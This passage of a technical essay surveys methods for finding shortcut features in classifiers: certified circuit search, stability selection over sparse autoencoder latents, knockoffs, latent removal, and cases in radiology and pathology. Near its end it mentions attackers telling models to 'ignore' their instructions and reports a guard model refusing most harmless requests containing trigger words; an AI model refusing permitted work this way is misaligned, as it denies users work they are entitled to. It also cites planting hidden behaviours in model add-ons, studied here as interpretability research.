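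The gains depend on the network and on how the search scores units. In a vision transformer, the best scores of certified and uncertified circuits differed by at most about two points. In ResNet-101, scoring units by their activation instead of their relevance to the output reduced the gain on ImageNet from 12 points to 2.

The scores can be misleading because each circuit is tested only on photographs of its own class. A crocodile circuit that output "crocodile" for every photograph would score 1. This may be why a third of the network can score 0.94 on photographs where the whole network scores 0.07. The photographs in the last row of the table show objects that belong to none of the network's classes, so a score of 0.98 can only mean that the circuits assign their own class to things outside it. Ruling this out would require counting how often the crocodile circuit outputs "crocodile"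 for photographs of other animals. The ImageNet row is also weaker evidence because it uses the same photographs for the search and the test.

In the GPT-2 small experiments, the first problem does not affect the names task, where the right answer changes from prompt to prompt. On this task, the certified circuit answered every ordinary test prompt correctly with 58% fewer edges than the uncertified one. On a harder version with distracting text added, the certified circuit scored 0.91 and the uncertified one 0.85.

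### Why the wrists dropped out

Anani and colleagues argue that abstention removes spurious cues. For the class "digital watch", they looked at the photographs that activated particular units most strongly. The certified units responded to watch faces and dials. The uncertified circuit also included units on which the method abstained, and these responded mostly to things that often appear with watches, such as hands and wrists. The certified circuit for this class was 34% smaller and scored 26% higher. For the African crocodile, the method kept a unit that responded to teeth and abstained on one that responded to a bird.

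The examples are plausible, but instability could explain them without any help from the difference between intended features and shortcuts. Suppose a unit scores 1 on photographs that show a wrist and 0 on the others, and the search keeps units with an average score above 0.5. The unit's selection frequency then depends on how many of the 50 photographs show a wrist:

| Photographs with a wrist | Selection frequency | Decision |
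|---|---|---|
| 10 of 50 | below 0.1% | Out |
| 25 of 50 | about 44% | Abstain |
| 40 of 50 | above 99.9% | In |

The unit responds to the same cue in all three rows, but the method abstains when about half of the photographs show a wrist and certifies the unit when most of them do. It would also abstain on a unit that responds to the watch face if half of the photographs showed the watch from behind.

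A rare cue can also be certified if the unit responds to it strongly enough. If the unit scored 20 on each of the ten photographs with wrists, one of them would be enough to lift the average above 0.5 in a resample of ordinary size. At least one of the ten remains after deletion in 99.4% of resamples. Anani and colleagues do not report how many of the watch photographs show a wrist, though counting them would be a simple first check of their explanation.

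If the hospital tag appears on 95% of the arthritic knees, about 47 of 50 radiographs will have it, and the method would certify a unit that detects this shortcut. With r = 1, the certificate covers one changed radiograph, but lowering the tag's share to half would take about 22 replacements. Even with 1,000 radiographs and r = 59, the edits could lower the tag's share only from 95% to about 89%. Any dependable shortcut is stable across resamples because it remains common in each one.

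Abstention can also mislead an audit, because it removes a unit from the circuit but not from the classifier. If the engineer's method abstained from a tag unit because half of her radiographs had the tag, she would see a circuit made up of bone detectors, while the network in the hospital went on using the tag. She should therefore inspect the units from which the method abstains as closely as the certified ones.

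The results on shifted photographs are better evidence for Anani and colleagues' view than the pictures of wrists. If the certified units had responded mainly to the usual backgrounds, the circuits should have failed on objects in new surroundings. They scored 0.93, although this collection covered only six classes and the circuits may have predicted their own class too often. Anani and colleagues also ran an experiment that avoids the problem of over-prediction because it does not use the scores. They repeated the search on each shifted collection and compared the new circuits with the ones from ImageNet. The certified circuits generally overlapped more than the uncertified ones, with the largest gains on the new contexts and on the photographs chosen to fool classifiers. On objects outside the 1,000 classes, the overlap varied widely for both.

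Unlike random deletion, this comparison changes the environment. It suggests that the certified units depend less on the peculiarities of one collection of photographs. It can't rule out reliance on a cue that appears with the object in every collection, such as the wrist in photographs of watches.

### A planted tag for the circuit search

None of Anani and colleagues' experiments plants a shortcut in the network. The blur and the new backgrounds change only the test photographs, and nobody knows for certain which units carry a shortcut. A test with a known answer could use the engineer's radiographs:

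1. Train one network on radiographs where the tag agrees with the arthritis label 95% of the time, and a control network where the tag appears equally often with and without arthritis.
2. Paste the tag into new images to confirm that the first network relies on it and the second does not.
3. Find the units that respond when the tag is pasted in, and confirm that switching them off removes its effect on the first network's answers.
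4. Run the certification on sets of arthritic knees in which 10%, 50% and 95% of the images have the tag.
5. Record whether the method certifies the tag units, abstains from them or leaves them out, and do the same for units that respond to the narrowed gap.

If the method abstains because it detects shortcuts, it should abstain from the tag units even in the 95% set, but if it responds only to instability, it should certify them there. Testing the control network would show whether the method also certifies tag units that have no influence on the answer. The researchers should also run each circuit on healthy knees and count the false alarms.

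Researchers have already carried out parts of this test. Żukowska and colleagues pasted misleading words onto photographs, then compared the photographs with and without the words to find the circuits that carried the words' signal. In CLIP, a model that matches images to text, large words changed the answer to match the word in 39.1% of cases. Suppressing the signal in those circuits reduced this to 2.8%, while accuracy on clean photographs fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. Doing the same in random circuits of the same size did not have this effect. This is good evidence that a search can locate a cue the experimenter already knows, and the same technique could be used for the third step above.

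Scoring for such a test must allow for more than one right answer. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers planted a hidden behaviour in chosen units of a small add-on to a model. Switching off all the chosen units removed the behaviour on every test prompt. Keeping only those units reproduced it in just two of eleven models, because some of those units suppressed the behaviour once the rest of the add-on was off. Yet in all eleven models, some smaller group of the chosen units was enough to produce it, and other working circuits mixed chosen units with ordinary ones. A benchmark requiring an exact match with the planted units would have marked those circuits as wrong. A fairer criterion would be whether switching off the circuit the search returns stops the tag from changing the answer.

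## Selecting among dictionary features that are numerous and change with the seed

A circuit search can show the engineer which units matter to an answer, but she can approve or reject a unit only if she knows what it responds to. Single neurons are poor units for this purpose because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. If a neuron responds to both the hospital tag and the edge of a bone, removing it to eliminate the shortcut also damages the intended feature.

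In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tried to remove a gender shortcut from a text classifier. They could interpret essentially none of the neurons involved, so they could not decide which to remove. On a grammar task, they needed about 1,500 neurons to account for half of the performance of Pythia-70M, a small language model. Fewer than 100 sparse autoencoder units accounted for most of the performance. This comparison gives the autoencoders an advantage, because their circuits also included error terms that can each carry a lot of information.

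*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that researchers have given up on neurons too early and should at least use them as a baseline. It concedes that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### How an autoencoder supplies candidates

At each layer, a language model represents a word or part of a word (a token) as a list of numbers, h. A sparse autoencoder turns this list into a much longer one, z, and then tries to rebuild h from it:

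z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training makes the reconstruction ĥ as close to h as possible while σ keeps most entries of z at zero. Each entry is a latent, and each column of W_dec is the direction that one latent adds to ĥ. These directions form a dictionary. Some autoencoders penalise the sum of the entries of z, much as the Lasso penalises coefficients. The TopK type instead keeps the k largest entries and sets the others to zero. Researchers then label a latent by reading the texts on which it is most active.

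Stability selection needs a table with named columns of which only a few matter, and this seems to provide one. The engineer could compute z for each input and run the Lasso on random halves of the rows. But the table may be incomplete, because the autoencoders that Marks and colleagues used missed between 1% and 15% of the variance in the model's activations, and a shortcut in that remainder has no column. Another autoencoder might also produce different columns.

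### How much of the dictionary survives a new seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the seed for the autoencoder's initial weights. They paired the latents of two dictionaries to maximize total similarity. A latent counted as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

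About 30% of the latents were shared in a dictionary of 131,000 for the language model Llama 3 8B, and 42% in a dictionary of about 33,000 for the smaller Pythia-160M. About 35% of the latents in one Pythia-160M dictionary had no counterpart in any of eight others. Some of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its nearest partner in another dictionary pointed in an almost unrelated direction.

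Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated each latent's reappearance probability, which is the chance that a new training run contains a latent whose decoder direction has a cosine of at least 0.7 with the original's. They trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 latents each on the same GPT-2 activations, in the same order. For each latent, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a match. The estimate resembles a selection frequency, except that only the seed changes between runs and the rows stay the same.

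The mean was about 0.75. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, partly because Gerasimov and colleagues do not require the encoder directions to match, and partly because the models and dictionary sizes differ. They call a latent stable if its probability is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. The shares depend on the type of autoencoder and on how many latents are active per token:

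| Type | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |

The most stable dictionary type explains the least variance, so an auditor who chooses it gets a more repeatable list of features that leaves out more of the model. Longer training improves stability only up to a point. With TopK, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

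*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) tested higher numbers of active latents. For Pythia-70M, 64.2% of latents were stable with 64 active per token and 55.7% with 128, but only 3.4% with 256. Much of the last drop comes from failed training, because 69% of the latents in that dictionary never fired. Among those that fired often enough to measure, about 16% were stable, still a large drop. Pythia-70M's activations have only 512 dimensions, so using 256 directions at once is barely sparse, and many different dictionaries may fit about equally well.

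Lim and colleagues also define stability more loosely. They trained three autoencoders per setting and called a latent stable if it had a match in both of the other autoencoders. A latent with a reappearance probability of 0.8 would pass 64% of the time, although it is well below Gerasimov and colleagues' cut-off.

Averages can also make dictionaries look more alike than they are. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) reports that TopK autoencoders can reach an average similarity of 0.80 between paired latents. That average could come from 70% of the pairs matching perfectly and the rest having a similarity of 0.33. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) therefore reports both the average and the share of latents above a cut-off.

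### More data, and shared starting points

Stability selection changes the rows as well as the seed. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* comes closer to that by training dictionaries on random subsets of 500 million activations and comparing each with one trained on the full set. For the language model Gemma-2-2B, the table gives the share of latents that met Paulo and Belrose's strict definition of a match.

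| Activations used | ReLU | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28.4% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 41.1% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 47.3% | 28.9% |

By 25 million activations, the reconstructions were already about as good as those of the full-data autoencoder, so good reconstruction is not evidence that an auditor has found repeatable latents. The figures may even be too favourable. In two of the three example pairs the researchers show, the matched latents have the same position in both dictionaries. This would be very unlikely if the runs had started from different weights, so they probably shared the same initial weights.

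The researchers also prove that dictionaries trained on part of the data and on all of it converge as the data grow, under four conditions. Both runs must use the same objective, the subset must become representative, training must approach the best solution, and all the best solutions must contain the same latents. More data can help meet the second and third conditions, but not the fourth if several dictionaries describe the activations equally well.

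Dictionaries can look stable across training runs because the runs shared a starting point. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) report in *Aligned Training* that archetypal autoencoders, which were designed for stability, appeared stable only because their runs shared an initialisation. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind had used one seed for every autoencoder in its public Gemma Scope collection, so similarities between those dictionaries may partly reflect the seed. Brzozowski and Chung's own method fixes the inner product of each latent's encoder and decoder directions at 1. It made independently trained dictionaries more alike without adding any settings to tune.

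### What a stability filter would keep

Suppose the engineer's hospital also uses a classifier that reads written reports, and she wants to discard every latent that does not reappear in most dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues provide good evidence for this filter. They silenced a random set of stable latents, then four times as many unstable ones. Unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%, so the unstable set still fired more in total. Silencing it hardly affected the reconstruction and only slightly worsened the model's next-token predictions. Silencing the stable set did much more damage.

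They also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Almost no latents were stable across seeds, yet an automatic labelling method could still produce high-scoring explanations for many latents. A stability filter would have caught this failure, which someone reading the labels might have missed.

The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the automatic explanations for unstable latents and 11.3% of those for stable latents, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively. Many unstable latents respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Shortcuts in text often take this form, such as a department code at the top of a report or the site-naming line that Hasić and colleagues planted. It is therefore reasonable to infer that a stability filter used in an audit could discard the latent that carries the shortcut, although Gerasimov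 and colleagues did not test this with a planted shortcut.

This risk remains even though unstable latents have a small effect on the language model, because the researchers measured that effect on general text, where a department code would almost never appear. The code might appear in half of the hospital's reports, and a classifier trained on them could give the code's direction a large weight.

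The filter would probably not remove every latent of this kind. If the explanations are representative, about 970 of the 8,550 stable latents in the main setting and 620 of the 1,600 unstable ones had the word "substring" in their explanations. A surface cue can have a stable latent, but the engineer cannot assume that hers does. She should use stability to decide which latents to examine first, and still test the unstable ones that respond to headings, codes and formatting in her reports.

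She may not need 96 autoencoders to identify the stable latents, because Lim and colleagues predicted stability from six measurements of a single dictionary. Their predictor scored a randomly chosen stable latent higher than a randomly chosen unstable one 87% of the time. The best single measurement was crowding, the average similarity between a latent's direction and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. More crowded latents were more likely to reappear.

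### Selecting a subspace

An unstable latent may reflect something real that is represented differently in each run. Suppose a latent in one dictionary and the nearest latent in another lie in the same plane, 50 degrees apart. Their cosine is 0.64, so they do not match. Yet both dictionaries may use that plane for the same information, with latents pointing in different directions within it.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders with different seeds on synthetic 32-dimensional data built from 100 known features. Eighty of the features had unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. The autoencoders found the 80 almost every time, but latents for the other 20 had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25. The latents for these 20 features still occupied similar subspaces across seeds. In GPT-2, too, the main directions of the unstable latents from one seed were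 a good approximation of those from another.

Lim and colleagues dispute part of this account. They found that matched latents fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best matches were almost uncorrelated with the original. The agreement was strongest in crowded regions, where a latent could have passed the 0.7 cut-off by matching an arbitrary neighbour if the region merely offered many interchangeable directions. This is good evidence that stable latents have true counterparts. It is much weaker evidence about unstable latents, which by definition have no match to check, so the shared-subspace explanation may still hold for them.

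If it does, the engineer could select subspaces in place of single latents. *False Discovery and Its Control in Low Rank Estimation* (2018) generalises stability selection in this way. It estimates a subspace from each subsample and combines the results while controlling false discoveries. A simple score shows the connection with ordinary selection frequencies. Let P_b be the matrix that projects onto the subspace found in run b, let P̄ be the average of these matrices, and let u be a direction of length 1:

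score(u) = uᵀ P̄ u

This score is the average share of u's squared length that lies inside the subspaces. If every run selects whole columns of a fixed table, each column's share is 1 or 0 in each run, so its score is its selection frequency. Both latents in the example would score 1, even though they don't match each other.

The score should be compared with that of a random direction, which averages r/d for an r-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space. For a plane in 32 dimensions, this is about 0.06, so a score of 0.9 would be striking. But Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents in GPT-2 span the equivalent of about 60% of its 768 dimensions, so a random direction would score about 0.6. Such a subspace is also far too large for the engineer to interpret, and removing it would destroy much of the model's activation.

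She would need a smaller test. She could take pairs of reports that differ only in the department code, find the latents that change, and check whether they span a similar subspace in several dictionaries. This should work even if no single latent reappears, but she would have to suspect the code beforehand.

### Knockoffs for latents

Even with a fixed dictionary, an auditor who examines thousands of latents will find some that match the labels by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses this with knockoffs, the artificial copies that provide a baseline for each feature's score. The task was to tell positive from negative film reviews using Pythia-70M's activations on 4,096 sentences. From a dictionary of 32,768 latents, Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activation, made a knockoff of each, and fitted a logistic regression with a Lasso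 penalty to all 1,024 columns. With a target false discovery rate of 10%, the method selected 129 latents.

If the 10% target holds, about 13 of the 129 selected latents are false on average. But Enkhbayar drew the knockoffs from a normal distribution, and latents are not normally distributed, since they are never negative and are often exactly zero. One of the ten highest-ranked latents was active on only 5% of the inputs, while a normal knockoff of it would almost never be zero. The knockoff guarantee holds only if swapping a latent with its knockoff leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, and this swap would change it. The 10% is therefore approximate, and nobody has measured how far off it is for these latents.

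Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% of the latents carry no signal for the task. Of these 383 latents, 203 scored above their knockoffs and 180 did not, which is close to the even split that irrelevant latents would produce. But a latent that duplicates another can also score no higher than its knockoff, so a rejected latent is not necessarily harmless.

The selected latents help predict the reviews' labels, but this does not show that any model relies on them. If the engineer used her classifier's answers as the outcome instead of the true labels, she would learn which latents are associated with those answers, but not whether the classifier relies on them. Enkhbayar makes the same distinction and suggests combining knockoffs with interventions on the latents.

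### The error bound in a dense setting

Meinshausen and Bühlmann's bound on false selections, q²/((2π − 1)p), becomes much weaker when a large share of the latents matter. Suppose a base selector picks 64 of 16,384 latents from each half-sample. With a threshold of 0.9, the bound is 64²/(0.8 × 16,384), or about 0.3 false selections. If it picks 129 of 512, the number Enkhbayar's method selected, the bound is 129²/(0.8 × 512), or about 41. At most 143 latents can then pass, so the bound would allow more than a quarter of a full list to be false. The selector would have to pick no more than 20 of the 512 to keep the bound at or below one.

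The second bound is not valid if p counts the whole dictionary, because the theorem assumes that all noise latents have the same chance of selection, and the latents that Enkhbayar excluded beforehand had none. Counting them, with p = 32,768, would lower the bound from 41 to 0.6 without changing the selection. Dead latents cause the same problem. If only 2,000 of the 16,384 latents in the first example are ever active on the hospital's reports, the bound rises from 0.3 to 2.6.

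Shah and Samworth's version does not need that assumption, but counting the whole dictionary would not help there either, because their limit would then cover only latents that the selector picks in less than 0.4% of runs. The limit would not cover a latent that the selector picks by mistake in 5% of runs.

A selector for latents therefore needs a strict cut-off. In Gemma-2-2B, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that 10,700 to 31,100 latents per example had nonzero attribution scores. If a selector kept 10,700 latents, the bound would be 143 even in a dictionary of a million latents.

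All of these calculations assume that the columns are the same in every half-sample. The engineer should therefore train the autoencoder once, on separate text, before she splits her reports. As with a single pretrained network, the guarantee then covers only selection from that dictionary. If she retrained the autoencoder on every half, a latent's selection frequency could not exceed the share of dictionaries that contain it. A latent that reappears in 75% of them would miss a threshold of 0.9 even if the selector picked it whenever it was present.

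### Removing latents and measuring the classifier

Removing a latent and checking how the classifier's answers change is a more direct test of reliance. Marks and colleagues did this with short professional biographies. They trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses, using only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label perfectly. They then tested it on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

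Their circuit search found 67 latents that contributed to the classifier's accuracy. After looking at the texts that activated each one, the researchers judged 55 to be irrelevant to the profession and set them to zero, without needing examples of male nurses or female professors. The table gives percentages on the balanced test set. "Gender" is how often the answer agrees with the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. The last column is the accuracy for the worst of the four groups.

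| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen using balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| 55 latents removed, chosen using balanced data | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 latents removed, chosen by reading | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

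This is strong evidence that the original classifier relied on the removed latents and that people could recognise them. The neurons did worse even though the researchers chose them with labels that an auditor would not normally have.

In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) used larger models and replaced the circuit search with the Lasso itself. They fitted it to the latents of one layer, ranked the latents by coefficient size, and removed those they judged to be related to gender. The table shows the worst-group accuracy.

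| Classifier | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.4 | 4.1 | 23.4 |
| Latents removed | 75.8 | 50.5 | 69.8 |
| Latents removed, then retrained | 88.7 | 92.9 | 91.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 91.4 | 91.7 | 90.5 |

On Gemma-2-2B, removing the latents without retraining left worst-group accuracy at about chance, although the measure of gender had fallen to 50.7%. The classifier retrained without those latents reached 92.9%, so the remaining latents still carried enough information about profession. The original classifier had probably given that information too little weight, since gender alone was enough to fit its training data. A classifier can therefore stay inaccurate after a shortcut is removed, so a poor score does not prove that the shortcut is still there.

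Yin and colleagues' method would be an easy base selector for stability selection. It took 47 seconds on Gemma-2-2B, excluding the time to interpret the latents, so 100 half-samples would take less than 80 minutes. They report a single list for each model, not selection frequencies. Resampling would not distinguish the shortcut from the intended feature here either, so a person would still have to read the latents.

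The Lasso can also link latents just because they occur together. In another experiment, Yin and colleagues traced connections between the latents of GPT-2 on example sentences from linguistics. Their circuit connected a latent for words ending in "-self" with one for hunger and thirst. They call this link spurious and suggest it arose because the two often appeared in the same sentence.

### Images and repeated autoencoders

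*Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues) chose latents in image classifiers by correlation instead of by reading them. It used images labelled for the presence of a known shortcut and silenced the 1% of latents whose activity correlated most with it. In a ResNet50 for skin cancer, where coloured patches were the shortcut, accuracy for the worst group rose from 33.5% to 74.9% with 25 labelled images per group. For land and water birds, it rose from 67.9% to 83.3%. The method also worked on the skin images when the labelled examples were all benign, so an auditor may not need to find the rare cancers with a patch.

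With the same number of labels, the older AlexNet network gained less than ResNet50 on the skin images, where accuracy for its worst group rose from 38.6% to 52.8%. It gained more than ResNet50 on the bird images, but accuracy for its worst group reached only 41.2%. With 200 labelled images per group, refitting AlexNet's last layer on balanced data did better on the skin images than silencing latents (66.1% against 58.9%).

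Ahsan and colleagues ran each experiment with three seeds, retraining the autoencoder each time. The standard deviation of the worst-group accuracy was at most 1.1 percentage points when they had labelled examples from all four groups. They did not report whether the same latents recurred. Removing latents can have a repeatable effect even if the latents differ between seeds, and the effect matters more for an audit.

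However, accuracy is a poor guide to which latents carried the shortcut. On the bird images, it stayed about the same until the researchers had silenced more than 70% of the latents. They see this as evidence that the shortcut and the intended features are well separated. But it also means that silencing a list with many harmless latents would have preserved accuracy as well as silencing a short, accurate one.

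### When removal becomes a benchmark

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) turns the gender and profession test into an automatic score for comparing autoencoders. It replaces the human reader with a language model, or with a probe trained to detect the unwanted attribute. The score is higher if removing the chosen latents makes the classifier more accurate on balanced data.

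*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports serious faults in the version now in common use. Five evaluations of one autoencoder, each removing 500 latents, averaged 0.351, and two single scores would have to differ by at least 0.086 for the difference to be meaningful. With 10 latents removed, the score fell during training for two of four autoencoders, as if they were getting worse. When Chanin trained four similar variants with three seeds each, the best-scoring variant was different for each seed. On artificial data where the true features were known, worse autoencoders scored better when many latents were removed.

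This weakens claims that one kind of autoencoder is better at isolating shortcuts. Brzozowski and Chung's method mostly improved this score, but readers have to judge the size of the improvement against the noise. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* found no steady improvement with more data. Chanin's results do not undermine an engineer's test of whether one particular classifier's answers change.

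For that test, she could insert the department code into reports that lack it and count how often the classifier's answer changes, then repeat the count with the suspected latents silenced. She should keep the autoencoder's reconstruction error in the activations both times, so that the two counts differ only in those latents. If the code still changes answers after the silencing, part of its signal passes through latents she missed or through the error. Silencing equally active latents that do not respond to the code would show how much of the effect comes from disturbing the activations at all. She can repeat the procedure with several independently trained autoencoders and record how often it removes the code's effect, without matching latents between them.

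## How shortcuts were found in classifiers in use

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers knew the shortcut in advance. With classifiers built for hospitals or for filtering text, someone usually had to discover the shortcut, often by testing the classifier on data from elsewhere. The hospital classifiers described here were research models or copies of published ones, and few if any guided patients' treatment. Text filters are commonly used to protect language models.

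### Pneumonia and the hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* uses 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Labels taken from radiologists' reports recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana University's network. A network trained on the pooled images from Mount Sinai and the NIH scored 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana. As with the cats and dogs, the score compares random pairs, here one patient with pneumonia and one without.

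The network's home score, on the pooled images, was higher than its scores on Mount Sinai's images alone (0.805) and the NIH's alone (0.733). This score is based on pairs of patients, one with pneumonia and one without. In nearly three quarters of the pairs, the patient with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the other from the NIH. A rule that ignores the X-rays and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient therefore scores 0.861.

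To test whether networks learn to use the hospital in this way, the researchers built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall rate of pneumonia the same in every set but varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | Home score | Indiana score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
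| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the disease in the training data, the better the networks did on images from the training hospitals and the worse they generally did on images from Indiana. This is stronger evidence of a shortcut than the first drop from 0.931 to 0.815, which could partly reflect differences between the patients or the labels.

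Resampling rows alone would not have revealed the problem, because pneumonia is far more common at Mount Sinai in any random half of the images. The score on images from the training hospitals had a 95% confidence interval of 0.927 to 0.936. This interval estimates how much the score would vary with other images from those same hospitals, so it did not indicate how the classifier would perform in Indiana.

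Stability selection could have raised suspicion if the data had included a column for the hospital, because the selector would have picked it almost every time and someone reading the list could have objected. But the network saw only images, and the signs of the hospital were spread across them. Another network, trained to recognise the hospital, identified it correctly in more than 99.9% of the images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. In a sample of NIH images, an average of 36 of the 49 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. A selector working on regions might spread its choices over many of them, as with the five columns that identified the X-ray machine.

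### Swapping the markers on COVID-19 X-rays

Many early classifiers for COVID-19 had even worse training data. Their developers took X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of other patients from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt a classifier of this kind in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, using 112,120 X-rays from the NIH as negative examples and 408 images from scientific publications and websites as positive ones.

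The networks scored 0.992 on new images from these sources but 0.76 on images from Spain, so they kept about half their advantage over guessing. DeGrave and colleagues also trained networks on the Spanish images, where both classes came from the same region. These networks scored 0.995 on new Spanish images and 0.70 on the first collection. The gap did not shrink with simpler models, or when a Spanish image counted as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The second result makes it less likely that a difference in the labels caused the drop.

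The outside data showed that something was wrong but not what the networks relied on. Attribution maps highlighted the left/right markers, arrows and the edges of the images. Because these maps can highlight features that a network doesn't rely on, DeGrave and colleagues tested the markers by swapping them between a positive and a negative image. In their published example, the new marker raised the network's estimated probability that the negative image was positive from about one in a million to almost exactly one half. They also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and only four had a larger effect.

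The reverse swap lowered the estimate for the positive image, but only to about 99%, so the network would still have diagnosed COVID-19. These measurements are good evidence that the network relies on the markers. They also show that a network can rely on a shortcut even if the shortcut doesn't determine every diagnosis.

DeGrave and colleagues came close to testing whether resampling would have exposed the fault. They redrew most of the split between training, validation and test images at random each time they retrained a network. The networks looked excellent each time, and their scores on test images from these splits had a standard deviation of at most 0.006. Any two training sets shared most of their images, so this was a milder test than training on random halves, but random halves would have contained the same markers.

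Retraining still helped to check how widespread the problem was. Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that the team examined hundreds of models. *Challenges of AI driven diagnosis of chest X-rays transmitted through smart phones* describes similar findings by Pedrosa and colleagues, in which COVID-19 classifiers did much worse on datasets they were not trained on.

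Testing a classifier at new hospitals can also miss a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam there. If either is linked to COVID-19 at both the original and new hospitals, a classifier can use it at both, so even the score of 0.76 may be partly due to shortcuts.

A network trained to detect collapsed lungs could learn to detect chest tubes instead, because doctors insert them to treat the condition. It could still do well at any hospital that uses the same treatment, but it would miss untreated patients, for whom the diagnosis matters most. An auditor could check for this fault by measuring accuracy only among patients without a tube.

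### Accuracy within groups of tumours

Such a comparison exposed a problem with classifiers that examine microscope images of tumours to predict biomarkers, such as gene mutations, that help doctors choose a treatment. Dawood, Branson and colleagues (2026) found in *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* that biomarkers in the training data depended strongly on one another and on other features of the tumours. The study covered 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer, according to The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions* (2026).

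Mutations in the BRAF gene often occur with microsatellite instability, a sign of faulty DNA repair. A classifier can therefore predict the mutation by recognising the instability. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 tumours are unstable and that half of these have the mutation, compared with 5% of the other 800. A classifier that detects only the instability would score 0.80 on all the tumours. Within either group, it could not distinguish tumours with the mutation from those without it, so it would score 0.5, no better than chance.

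University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* reports that the classifiers were substantially less accurate when the researchers tested them within such groups. For some biomarkers, the classifiers were right just over 80% of the time, compared with about 75% for predictions from the tumour's grade, which pathologists already record. Comparing the classifiers only with guessing would therefore have overstated what they added.

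Resampling patients would not remove this shortcut, because the link between the biomarkers is part of the biology of the disease. The link may also hold at other hospitals, so testing the classifier there could miss the shortcut. The comparison by group can catch it, but only if someone has recorded the second biomarker.

A fall in performance within groups is weaker evidence of reliance than swapping a marker, because the tumours in one group may be harder to classify. The researchers did not change one biomarker while keeping the rest of the image fixed. In correspondence published by Nature Biomedical Engineering, reviewers of an early version of the paper questioned the support for some of its claims, and the editors asked for stronger evidence.

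Developers have not yet tested some classifiers of this kind on outside data. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, reports that accuracy was lower on outside data in several studies. It also describes a set of classifiers for four biomarkers, including BRAF, that their developers had tested at only one centre.

### Harmless requests with suspicious words

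Filters for harmful text can react to single words. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) gives the example of "kill", which is harmless in a question about stopping a computer process. Attackers often tell a language model to ignore its instructions, so "ignore" can also become a trigger. In *The Autonomy Tax* (2026), a language model trained to resist such attacks refused documentation about how "to ignore whitespace differences" when comparing files. It refused 70% to 71% of the harmless samples with trigger words, though there were only 61 samples in total.

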